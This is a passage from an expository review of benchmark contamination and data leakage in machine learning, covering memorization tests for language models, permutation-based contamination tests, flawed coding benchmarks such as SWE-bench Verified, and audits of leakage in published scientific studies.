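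Many researchers use a looser criterion, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. When Anand showed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 60% of each MATH-500 problem and set the ROUGE-L threshold at 0.75, the test flagged 31.5% of the problems with at most 8 words left to complete, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25.

Anand corrected for predictable endings by comparing each completion with those of other model families. A problem was flagged only if the other families' median ROUGE-L was below 0.5. This reduced the share of flagged problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and to at most 1.6% for the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. The problems that remained flagged are good evidence that the Qwen2.5 models had been trained on some of them. However, the correction also hides contamination that all the families share.

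The test can also miss contamination. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems, but DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a further-trained version of the same model, completed only 2.6% exactly. The extra training may have removed the model's ability to reproduce the exact wording but not the benefit of having seen the problems. Anand's results can't show whether this happened, so a low completion rate is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the problems.

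### Writing out problems that were not in the prompt

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a test that is much harder to pass by guessing. The researchers tested four base models, which are language models that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. They gave each model prompts containing several solved examples and one benchmark question, let it continue writing after its answer, and checked whether it produced other questions from the same test set. They counted a match only if the model reproduced the question, any answer options and the reference answer in full.

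After solving one problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in their published order, with the reference solutions. It even reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of them. The results for three of the 20 benchmarks, and the average scores on all of them, were:

| Base model | HumanEval problems written out | OpenBookQA (science) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
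|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when its leaked items count as wrong. But this adjustment doesn't estimate what ERNIE would have scored without the leak, because it gives no credit for leaked problems that the model could have solved anyway. A fairer comparison uses the published figures to calculate ERNIE's accuracy on only the problems not detected as leaked. On GSM8K, these made up 19.9% of the problems, and ERNIE's adjusted score was 17.2%, so it solved 17.2/19.9, or 86%, of them, compared with 91.2% overall. On OpenBookQA, it solved 97% of the problems not detected as leaked, compared with 98.6% overall.

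ERNIE may have been able to solve most of these problems without having seen them, or it may also have seen many of the problems it never wrote out. The strict matching rule certainly misses some that it had seen. HumanEval+ contains the same problems as HumanEval with revised reference solutions, yet the test found only 6.1% of its items in ERNIE's output. So the test proves that ERNIE's training data contained benchmark items, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score.

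Even this test can produce false matches. All four models appeared to leak 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a benchmark made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, because a model can produce one sentence by slightly changing the other.

### The published order of a benchmark

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, developed a test for contamination with a known false-alarm rate. It applies to benchmarks whose items are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the items was equally likely when the benchmark was made. A language model can assign a probability to any text, including a whole benchmark file. If the model was not trained on the file, there is no reason to expect it to assign the published order a higher probability than a random one. Training on the file can raise that probability, because the model may have memorised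 the order.

The simplest version shuffles the items m times and counts the shuffles, k, to which the model gives a higher probability than to the published order. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme without contamination, is

p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.01, and very strong evidence would need an enormous number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also used a faster version:

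1. Divide the file into blocks of consecutive items.
2. For each block, calculate the log-probability of the published order minus the average log-probability of shuffled orders.
3. Use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

If four blocks have differences of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2 and its standard error is 0.41. The t-statistic is 4.9, which gives a p-value of about 0.008.

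To check the method's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. Each test set appeared between 1 and 100 times. The p-values were close to zero for every test set with at least 10 copies, and the method sometimes detected a test set with only two copies. When they applied the method to four publicly available models, they found little evidence of contamination.

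That result doesn't rule out other kinds of contamination. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that the test can't detect paraphrases, files in another format, or items that entered the training data one at a time. The test also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

The false-alarm guarantee fails if the items are not exchangeable. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every model it tested except one. One of the benchmarks was XQuAD, which has several questions about each passage. If the published file keeps these questions together, a model that has never seen the file may still assign that order a higher probability than shuffled orders, because each question helps to predict the next. Shuffling a benchmark before publishing it would prevent this.

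### Telling old items from new ones

Other detectors compare the suspect items with reference items that the model can't have seen, usually because they are newer than its training data. If the model responds differently to the two sets, the detector reports contamination. But old and new texts also differ in topic and vocabulary, which can produce the same result without contamination.

Braun measured how much these differences reveal by training classifiers to separate the two sets without using the model under audit. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two sets, so guessing gives 0.5:

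| Items compared | How they were divided | Balanced accuracy without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages in WikiMIA, a benchmark for such detectors | By date | 0.855–0.856 |
| Training and validation texts from the Pile, a public text collection | Into similar sets | 0.490–0.521 |
| Inserted and withheld questions from one benchmark | At random | 0.508–0.515 |

A detector could therefore score about 0.85 on WikiMIA without detecting any memorization. Braun gives the example of a probe by Liu et al., a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which had an AUC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. On models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated, where both sets came from the same benchmark, its AUC was 0.540 for a benchmark inserted once and 0.519 for one inserted twice.

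One possible correction, subtracting a text-only classifier's accuracy from the probe's, made the problem worse when Braun tested it on simulated data without contamination. As the number of text features grew from 96 to 1,200, the text classifier became less accurate, so the probe looked better by comparison and the rate of false alarms rose from 3% to 99%.

Braun therefore designed a probe that compares accuracy between the model's layers and corrects for the pattern found in unseen items. It reads the activations before the model reaches the answer, because a later probe might detect that the model has the correct answer, which could be due to ability as well as memory.

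Braun then tried the probe on models trained with 7 or 50 copies of a benchmark. One of four tests, on the model with 7 copies, gave a p-value of 0.0075, but this rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for the uncertainty of the correction. The results for 50 copies were not significant, although Oren and colleagues' test had easily detected test sets with 10 or more copies.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, compared three other detectors on models with known training data:

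- LLM Dataset Inference combines many weak signs of memory, such as unusually high probabilities, and tests whether they are stronger for the suspect items than for unseen ones.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same with artificial reference texts, for cases where no suitable unseen items exist.
- CoDeC checks whether showing the model another item from the same dataset makes an item easier to predict. If it rarely helps, CoDeC reports contamination.

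In 32 checks on samples the size of a typical benchmark, half of them from the training data, the three detectors were right 28, 12 and 16 times. The third, CoDeC, was right half the time because it labelled every sample as training data. It responds to a model's familiarity with the style of a dataset as well as its recall of specific items, because a model that has learned the style gains little from another example, even if it has never seen the item being tested.

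LLM Dataset Inference did well here because it had unseen reference items of the same kind as the suspect items. It produced false alarms when the reference items differed from the suspect ones. Overall, the detectors were right in 201 of the study's 335 checks (60%).

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by writing new test items that match the old ones. The 1,000 problems in GSM1k match those in GSM8K in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solve them. As Braun recounts, some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while leading models showed little or no gap. A gap could mean that a model has memorized the old problems or adapted to their format, or that the new problems are slightly harder.

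### Why OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a bug, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would no longer report scores on the benchmark for two separate reasons, faulty tests and contamination.

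Software engineers checked for faulty tests in 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of all 138, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

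This amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the record of 80.9% at the time. The true limit may be higher, since some of these problems are very difficult rather than impossible. It may also be lower, since the engineers did not review the other 362 problems.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 produced one fix after a hint that a function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, but much of that fix follows from the hint. Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change when given only a problem's identification number, which is much harder to explain without exposure to the fix. OpenAI did not report how many of the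 500 problems each model could reproduce, so the size of the effect on scores is unknown.

Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, while contamination raises them by helping models pass. When a benchmark has both faults, contamination gives a model a particular advantage if it reveals the tests' hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the problem description did not clearly request. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and the software version that introduced it.

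*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for such knowledge in Terminal-Bench, another benchmark with hidden tests. Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned apparent hidden requirements while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor. When asked to list its instructions for a task on harmonising a melody, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test used. Individual cases are weaker evidence than the difference between the two models, because a model might guess such ranges from musical convention and an automatic judge counted the cases.

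A benchmark chosen to reduce contamination can still have faulty tests. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its own checks found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

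The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken tasks were impossible to pass, no model could exceed about 70%. The top-scoring model must therefore have passed at least a third of them. Some may be broken in ways that don't stop a model from passing, or the model may have learned what the hidden tests require, and we can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

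Automated detectors may help find contaminated problems. *BenchChecker* (2026), which uses only a model's written output, reports an AUC of about 0.9 for bug-fixing benchmarks and a false-alarm rate below 10%. But a rate just below 10% would flag almost 50 problems in a clean benchmark of 500. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its leakage checks, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaned subset.

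### Forecasts of data that did not yet exist

Testing a model on events after its release ensures that it cannot have memorized the answers. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) applies this test to models that forecast time series, such as electricity use or visits to a web page. Developers pretrain these models on large collections of series and offer them for forecasting new series without further training. The standard test data are older than the models and may have been in those collections.

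Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared six pretrained models with four classical methods and three models trained separately on each dataset. All forecasts began on 1 January 2026, after every model had been released. The pretrained models did best on five of seven groups of series. On electricity, Theta, a simple classical method, ranked first, though not significantly ahead of the best pretrained models. On exchange rates, no method did detectably better than any other.

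The table shows how the average error of the best pretrained model compared with the alternatives. The study gives the comparison with the best classical method. The last column, calculated from its published errors, also includes the models trained on each dataset:

| Series | Compared with the best classical method | Compared with the best method without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia visits, daily | 25.8% lower | 20.8% lower |
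| Wikipedia visits, weekly | 28.4% lower | 10.7% lower |
| Wikipedia visits, monthly | 16.9% lower | 16.9% lower |
| Weather, hourly | 12.5% lower | 4.6% lower |
| Air quality, hourly | 12.6% lower | 0.9% lower |
| Electricity, hourly | 10.6% higher | 10.6% higher |
| Exchange rates, daily | no detectable difference | no detectable difference |

In both comparisons, the pretrained models gained most on Wikipedia visits. Most of the training data for one of them, TimesFM, are records of such visits up to late 2023. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had expected the largest gains on regular or less noisy series, but neither regularity nor noise explained the pattern.

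Wikipedia visits might suit all pretrained models. To test this, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six models on each series, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty between series. TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than Chronos models on Wikipedia visits, but only 0.09 places better on the other data. This suggests that familiarity with Wikipedia visits gave TimesFM a small advantage.

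But that advantage explains little of the 28.4%. On the weekly series, the best Chronos model's error was also 26% below that of the best classical method. Either Chronos had learned from similar data too, or most of the gain has another cause. The developers of several of these models only summarize their training data, so the study could not compare familiar with unfamiliar domains across all the models. A stronger test would leave a whole domain out of pretraining, as the leave-one-dataset-out test does for classifiers.

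Testing on new data also works only for a limited time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark that is clean today may be in the next web crawl. Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore published programs that download the latest data instead of a fixed test set.

### Proteins already seen in pretraining

Pretraining can also undermine a careful split of biological data. Researchers training a model to predict protein interactions may keep proteins similar to the test proteins out of the training set. But if the model's inputs come from a protein language model such as ESM-2, the language model may already have been trained on the test proteins. That pretraining used only sequences, without labels for which proteins interact, so it isn't obvious that the overlap raises the test score.

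Szymborski and Emad tested this directly in *A flaw in using pre-trained pLLMs in protein-protein interaction inference models* by pretraining two versions of a small protein language model. The strict version's pretraining data excluded the proteins in the interaction test set, while the other version's data included them (Emad COMBINE Lab, *Definitions & Glossary*). Including the test proteins measurably raised the interaction scores. The effect did not necessarily extend to tasks involving a single protein, such as predicting the keywords that describe it.

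An earlier experiment, in *UDSMProt*, also found an effect, but a small one. Its classifiers labelled single proteins using tables that summarise which amino acids occur at each position in related sequences. They did better when the researchers had calculated these tables from the whole database, including relatives of the test proteins. *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining* (Hermann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2024) warns that published results may not hold for proteins very different from those used in pretraining.

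These findings suggest that the accuracy of 0.65 in *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau* may be partly due to ESM-2's having seen the test sequences, because ESM-2's representations accounted for the advantage over chance. Measuring this effect would require pretraining a version of ESM-2 without those sequences, which takes a lot of compute. Szymborski and Emad made the comparison practical by using small models, but the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

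### When familiarity is a real ability

Familiarity is arguably not a fault if a model will be used on the kind of data it learned from. Someone who forecasts Wikipedia visits benefits from a model that has learned how such visits behave, wherever it learned this. The 2026 test measures this benefit fairly because the models had to forecast events that had not yet happened.

The reply doesn't justify recall of test items. Knowing how the Django web framework works helps a model fix new bugs in it, but remembering a fix from years ago doesn't help once the bug is gone. The reply also doesn't support broader claims, such as that pretrained models forecast better in general. In the same study, a company forecasting electricity use would have gained no detectable benefit from using a pretrained model instead of Theta.

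Users also need to know whether their own data resemble the training data, which is hard to tell when developers don't disclose what they trained on. The safest check is to test the model on recent examples from the intended use. For claims about a skill rather than a particular domain, Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how to alter the test items without changing the skill they require, then reporting scores on both the original and altered items.

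MaxxBench is a test of this kind. It alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the test and found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. If the altered tasks are as hard as the originals, about a fifth of each model's original success rate depended on familiarity with the original tasks or recall of them. If the altered tasks are harder, that share is smaller.

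For proteins, the right test depends on which sequences will be available for pretraining. Human proteins are already in public databases, so a model used to predict interactions between them can legitimately learn from their sequences first. For a protein from a newly discovered virus, the strict version gives a more relevant score. Even that score may be too high, because Szymborski and Emad found that models with and without pretraining failed to predict interactions between human proteins and those of the virus that causes COVID-19.

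## Audits of the published literature

Individual cases show that models can overfit to their datasets, but not how often this happens in published studies. Several groups have tried to find out by checking papers for errors. They mostly count leakage, because a reviewer can often recognise it from a description of the methods, while finding a shortcut usually takes new experiments.

### Eight types of leakage

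Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had documented errors in their own field's use of machine learning. They sorted the leakage in these reviews into eight types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Reporting accuracy on the examples used for training |
| Preprocessing the training and test data together | Adding copies of rare cases before the split, so that copies end up on both sides |
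| Selecting features on all the data | Choosing the genes that best separate ill from healthy people, including the test patients |
| Duplicates | The same record in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | Predicting hypertension from the use of drugs that treat it |
| Temporal leakage | Testing on events from before some of the training data |
| Dependence between training and test examples | Different images of one patient in both sets |
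| Sampling bias in the test set | Leaving out borderline cases of autism, which are the hardest to diagnose |

By 2023, they had found 22 such reviews in 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. They also maintain an online list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. As of May 2024, it covered 41 reviews in 30 fields, with 648 affected papers.

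### Predicting civil wars

Most of these reviews relied on the text of the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan also checked the code for research on predicting civil wars. They found 12 recent papers that used a train-test split and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and those four were the only ones that claimed complex models, such as random forests, were better than logistic regression.

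Three of the four, by Muchlinski et al. (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019), had errors in how they filled in missing data. The preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gives AUCs from rerunning each analysis with and without the error:

| Paper | Best complex model, with leakage | Best logistic regression, with leakage | Best complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
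|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski et al. | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The fourth paper, Kaufman et al. (2019), included proxies for the outcome among its variables. After correction, none of its models did better than a baseline that repeated the previous year's outcome.

Muchlinski et al. had a test set in which more than 95% of the values were missing. They imputed the training and test data together, estimating the missing values from the other variables. Those variables included the outcome itself, war or peace, so the imputed test values contained information about the answers the model was supposed to predict.

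Kapoor and Narayanan demonstrated the effect in a simulation with equal numbers of war and peace cases and one variable, which averaged 1 for war and 0 for peace, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The best possible rule predicts war when the variable exceeds 0.5 and is right 69% of the time. The researchers deleted some of the values and imputed them as Muchlinski et al. had. Measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values, although deleting data should make prediction harder. In the extreme case where imputation replaced every missing value with the average for its outcome, a model could read the outcome from each imputed value. With 95% of values missing, it would score 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.69 = 98%.

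Random forests gained more from this than logistic regression because the imputed values fell within narrow ranges. A random forest can learn that values in a certain range indicate peace, but in logistic regression the predicted risk can only rise or only fall as a variable increases.

The corrected AUC of 0.64 is a poor estimate of how well civil wars can be predicted, because most of the test set's values are still missing. The correction still removes the evidence that complex models are better. This literature also had weaknesses other than leakage. Nine of the 12 papers compared models without any significance test or measure of uncertainty. One paper had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data, so its AUC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

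### How much each kind of leakage matters

Some leakage barely changes a model's score, so counting papers with leakage doesn't show how many of their results are wrong. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues measured the effects by introducing several kinds of leakage on purpose in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (2024). They used fMRI scans from four datasets to predict young people's age, attention problems and scores on a reasoning test. The predictions were based on the strength of the connections between brain regions, measured by how closely the regions' activity rises and falls together.

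The first row below gives the correlation between predicted and true values in one dataset of about 400 to 600 people. The other rows show how much each kind of leakage changed it:

| Procedure | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct procedure | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Selecting connections on all the data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Duplicating 20% of the participants | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
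| Splitting families between training and test data | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adjusting for other variables on all the data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

Correcting for differences between scanning sites on all the data changed the correlation by at most 0.01.

Selecting connections on all the data, including the test participants' data, made a useless predictor of attention problems look moderately accurate. The models used the 5% of connections most strongly related to the trait, out of about 36,000. Among 500 people, about 5% of connections unrelated to a trait will still correlate with it beyond ±0.09 by chance. If the test participants' data are used in the selection, these chance correlations are present in the test data too, and the model can add up almost 1,800 of them. Predictions of age were hardly affected because the scans contain a strong real signal for it. The effect was smallest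 in the largest dataset, which had almost 8,000 children, because chance correlations shrink as the sample grows.

The small effects also depend on the data. Most participants had no relatives in the dataset, so few families could be split between the training and test data. When Rosenblatt and colleagues used only twins, splitting the pairs raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.04. They also expect site correction on all the data to matter a lot if one site scanned all the patients and another all the healthy participants.

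Two studies of tabular data found a similar pattern. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared leaky and clean procedures on 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the variables using all the data, including the test set, is a textbook example of leakage, but it inflated the AUC by less than 0.005. Choosing among models by their test scores added 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random starting points added 0.045. Selecting features using all the data had a negligible effect on most datasets, but added 0.018 on those with more than one feature for every ten examples. The brain scans had about 70 features per person, which helps explain why the effect was so much larger for them.

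In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) isolated the role of the labels by adding a meaningless categorical feature to each dataset and replacing each category with the average outcome of its examples, including the test examples. With about two examples per category, this raised the AUC by 5.9 percentage points. With 50, the increase was only 0.6 points, because each test label made up much less of the average.

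Sharma also found that imputing missing values on all the data had almost no effect, unlike in the civil-war case. Sharma deleted only 20% of the values and replaced them with each variable's median, without using the outcome, whereas Muchlinski et al. used the outcome to impute almost the whole test set. Both procedures are the same type of leakage in Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy, so knowing the type alone isn't enough to tell whether a result is invalid.

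### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Khang, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* that many reported results in the field fail when researchers re-examine them. They support this with examples rather than a count of papers. In one example, DeepFam, a model that predicts protein function, performed well on proteins that closely resembled its training data but poorly on distant members of known families. It also gave confident wrong answers for functions absent from its training data.

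Khang and colleagues also show how an easy test set can make the worse of two methods look better. Suppose method A is right on 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, while method B is right on 99% and 60%. If A is tested on 900 easy and 100 hard cases, and B on 100 easy and 900 hard, A scores 90.5% and B scores 63.9%. A reader who compares the two papers' overall scores would choose the worse method.

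*Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) examined 95 papers and found leakage in about 65% of them. The papers contained 119 evaluations, of which 74 had leakage, 25 had none, and 20 were too poorly described to judge. The share of evaluations with leakage is therefore between 62% and 79%, depending on how many of those 20 had it.

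The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for evaluations with leakage and 86% for those without. Other differences between the studies could explain part of this gap, but six papers had tested the same data with and without leakage. In these, average accuracy fell from 99% to 88% when the researchers kept each person's recordings entirely in either the training set or the test set. Racz and Csukly made the same comparison on three public datasets, where the accuracy of an ensemble of decision trees fell from 94–97% to 65–82%.

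Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, drew a random sample of 101 papers from an estimated 1,585 in the field. They checked for nine kinds of problem and found 427 instances, with a median of four per paper. Only one paper had none. The nine kinds include incomplete reporting as well as faulty design, so these figures don't measure how common leakage is.

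### Why the counts are not a prevalence rate

Twenty of the 41 reviews in the Princeton list give the number of papers they examined. Together they found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. But one review, on legal prediction, accounts for 156 of the 560, and without it the share falls to 48%. The share ranges from 15% to 100% in individual reviews.

These percentages do not estimate how common leakage is in science as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that had found errors. A field where reviewers had found none would not appear in the list. Some entries cover a single paper already known to be faulty. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably describe their count as a lower bound on the number of affected papers, but the rate cannot be inferred from it.

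Reviewers also apply different standards. The 2022 preprint had a higher count, 329 papers, and treated all 62 papers in a review of COVID-19 imaging as affected, while the 2024 list counts only 16 of them. Verdicts on brain imaging vary just as widely:

- *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage, based on how they reported handling their data.
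- According to Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) found procedures consistent with leakage in 45% of the MRI studies in a meta-analysis.
- *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* found that only 2 of 44 studies met all three of its criteria for rigour.

These reviews covered different studies, and a study can fail a test of rigour without having leakage, so their conclusions may all be correct. But a review based on reported methods will miss errors that are visible only in the code. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have found the civil-war errors by reading the papers.

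Audits also miss shortcuts that involve no procedural error. A study could split the ISOT collection of real and fake news correctly and still train a model that only recognises the publisher. Kapoor and Narayanan's category of sampling bias covers some of these cases, but a reviewer would have to know about the shortcut to apply it.

The way the reviews were chosen probably makes the rate look too high, while hidden errors and uncounted shortcuts make it look too low. Nobody has measured the net effect of these biases on the combined list. A random sample, such as the one Destefanis and colleagues used, would avoid the selection bias. A sample of about 100 papers could estimate a rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points, though reviewers would still need the code and data to find hidden errors.

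### Reporting checklists

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers complete a "model info sheet" of 21 questions for each study. The answers have to justify the claims that the test data were not used to build the model, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test data represent the population the study is about. When they applied the sheet to the four faulty civil-war papers, it exposed every error, but this was an easy test because they already knew what the errors were. Researchers who don't realise that their imputation leaks information could sincerely answer that their training and test data are separate.

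Checking the answers requires the code, which takes reviewers a long time to read. Samsonau's program, scicode-lint, uses a small language model to search code for 66 kinds of error. On programming notebooks that people had checked for leakage, it found every case of faulty preprocessing, but 35% of its warnings were false alarms. It did not detect overlap between training and test data. On code from 38 published papers, it gave 21 warnings in its most serious category, which includes leakage. A larger language model judged only 5 of them correct. The program can suggest where a reviewer should look, but its warnings are too unreliable to count as an audit.

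*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a broader checklist that 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on. Its 32 items cover eight topics, including the study's goals, leakage and the limits of its conclusions. Some items could also draw attention to shortcuts, because researchers have to name the population their claim is about, list the sources of their training and test data, and justify why the data represent that population. A group that had pooled scans from two hospitals, for example, would have to explain why those scans support a claim about pneumonia in general.

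Kapoor and colleagues cite evidence that earlier checklists improved how researchers report their work. Better reporting makes errors easier to find, but it doesn't show that studies contain fewer errors or that their results hold up better on new data. Testing that would require comparing the error rates of similar studies done with and without a checklist. The reviewers counting the errors would need access to the code and shouldn't know which studies used a checklist.
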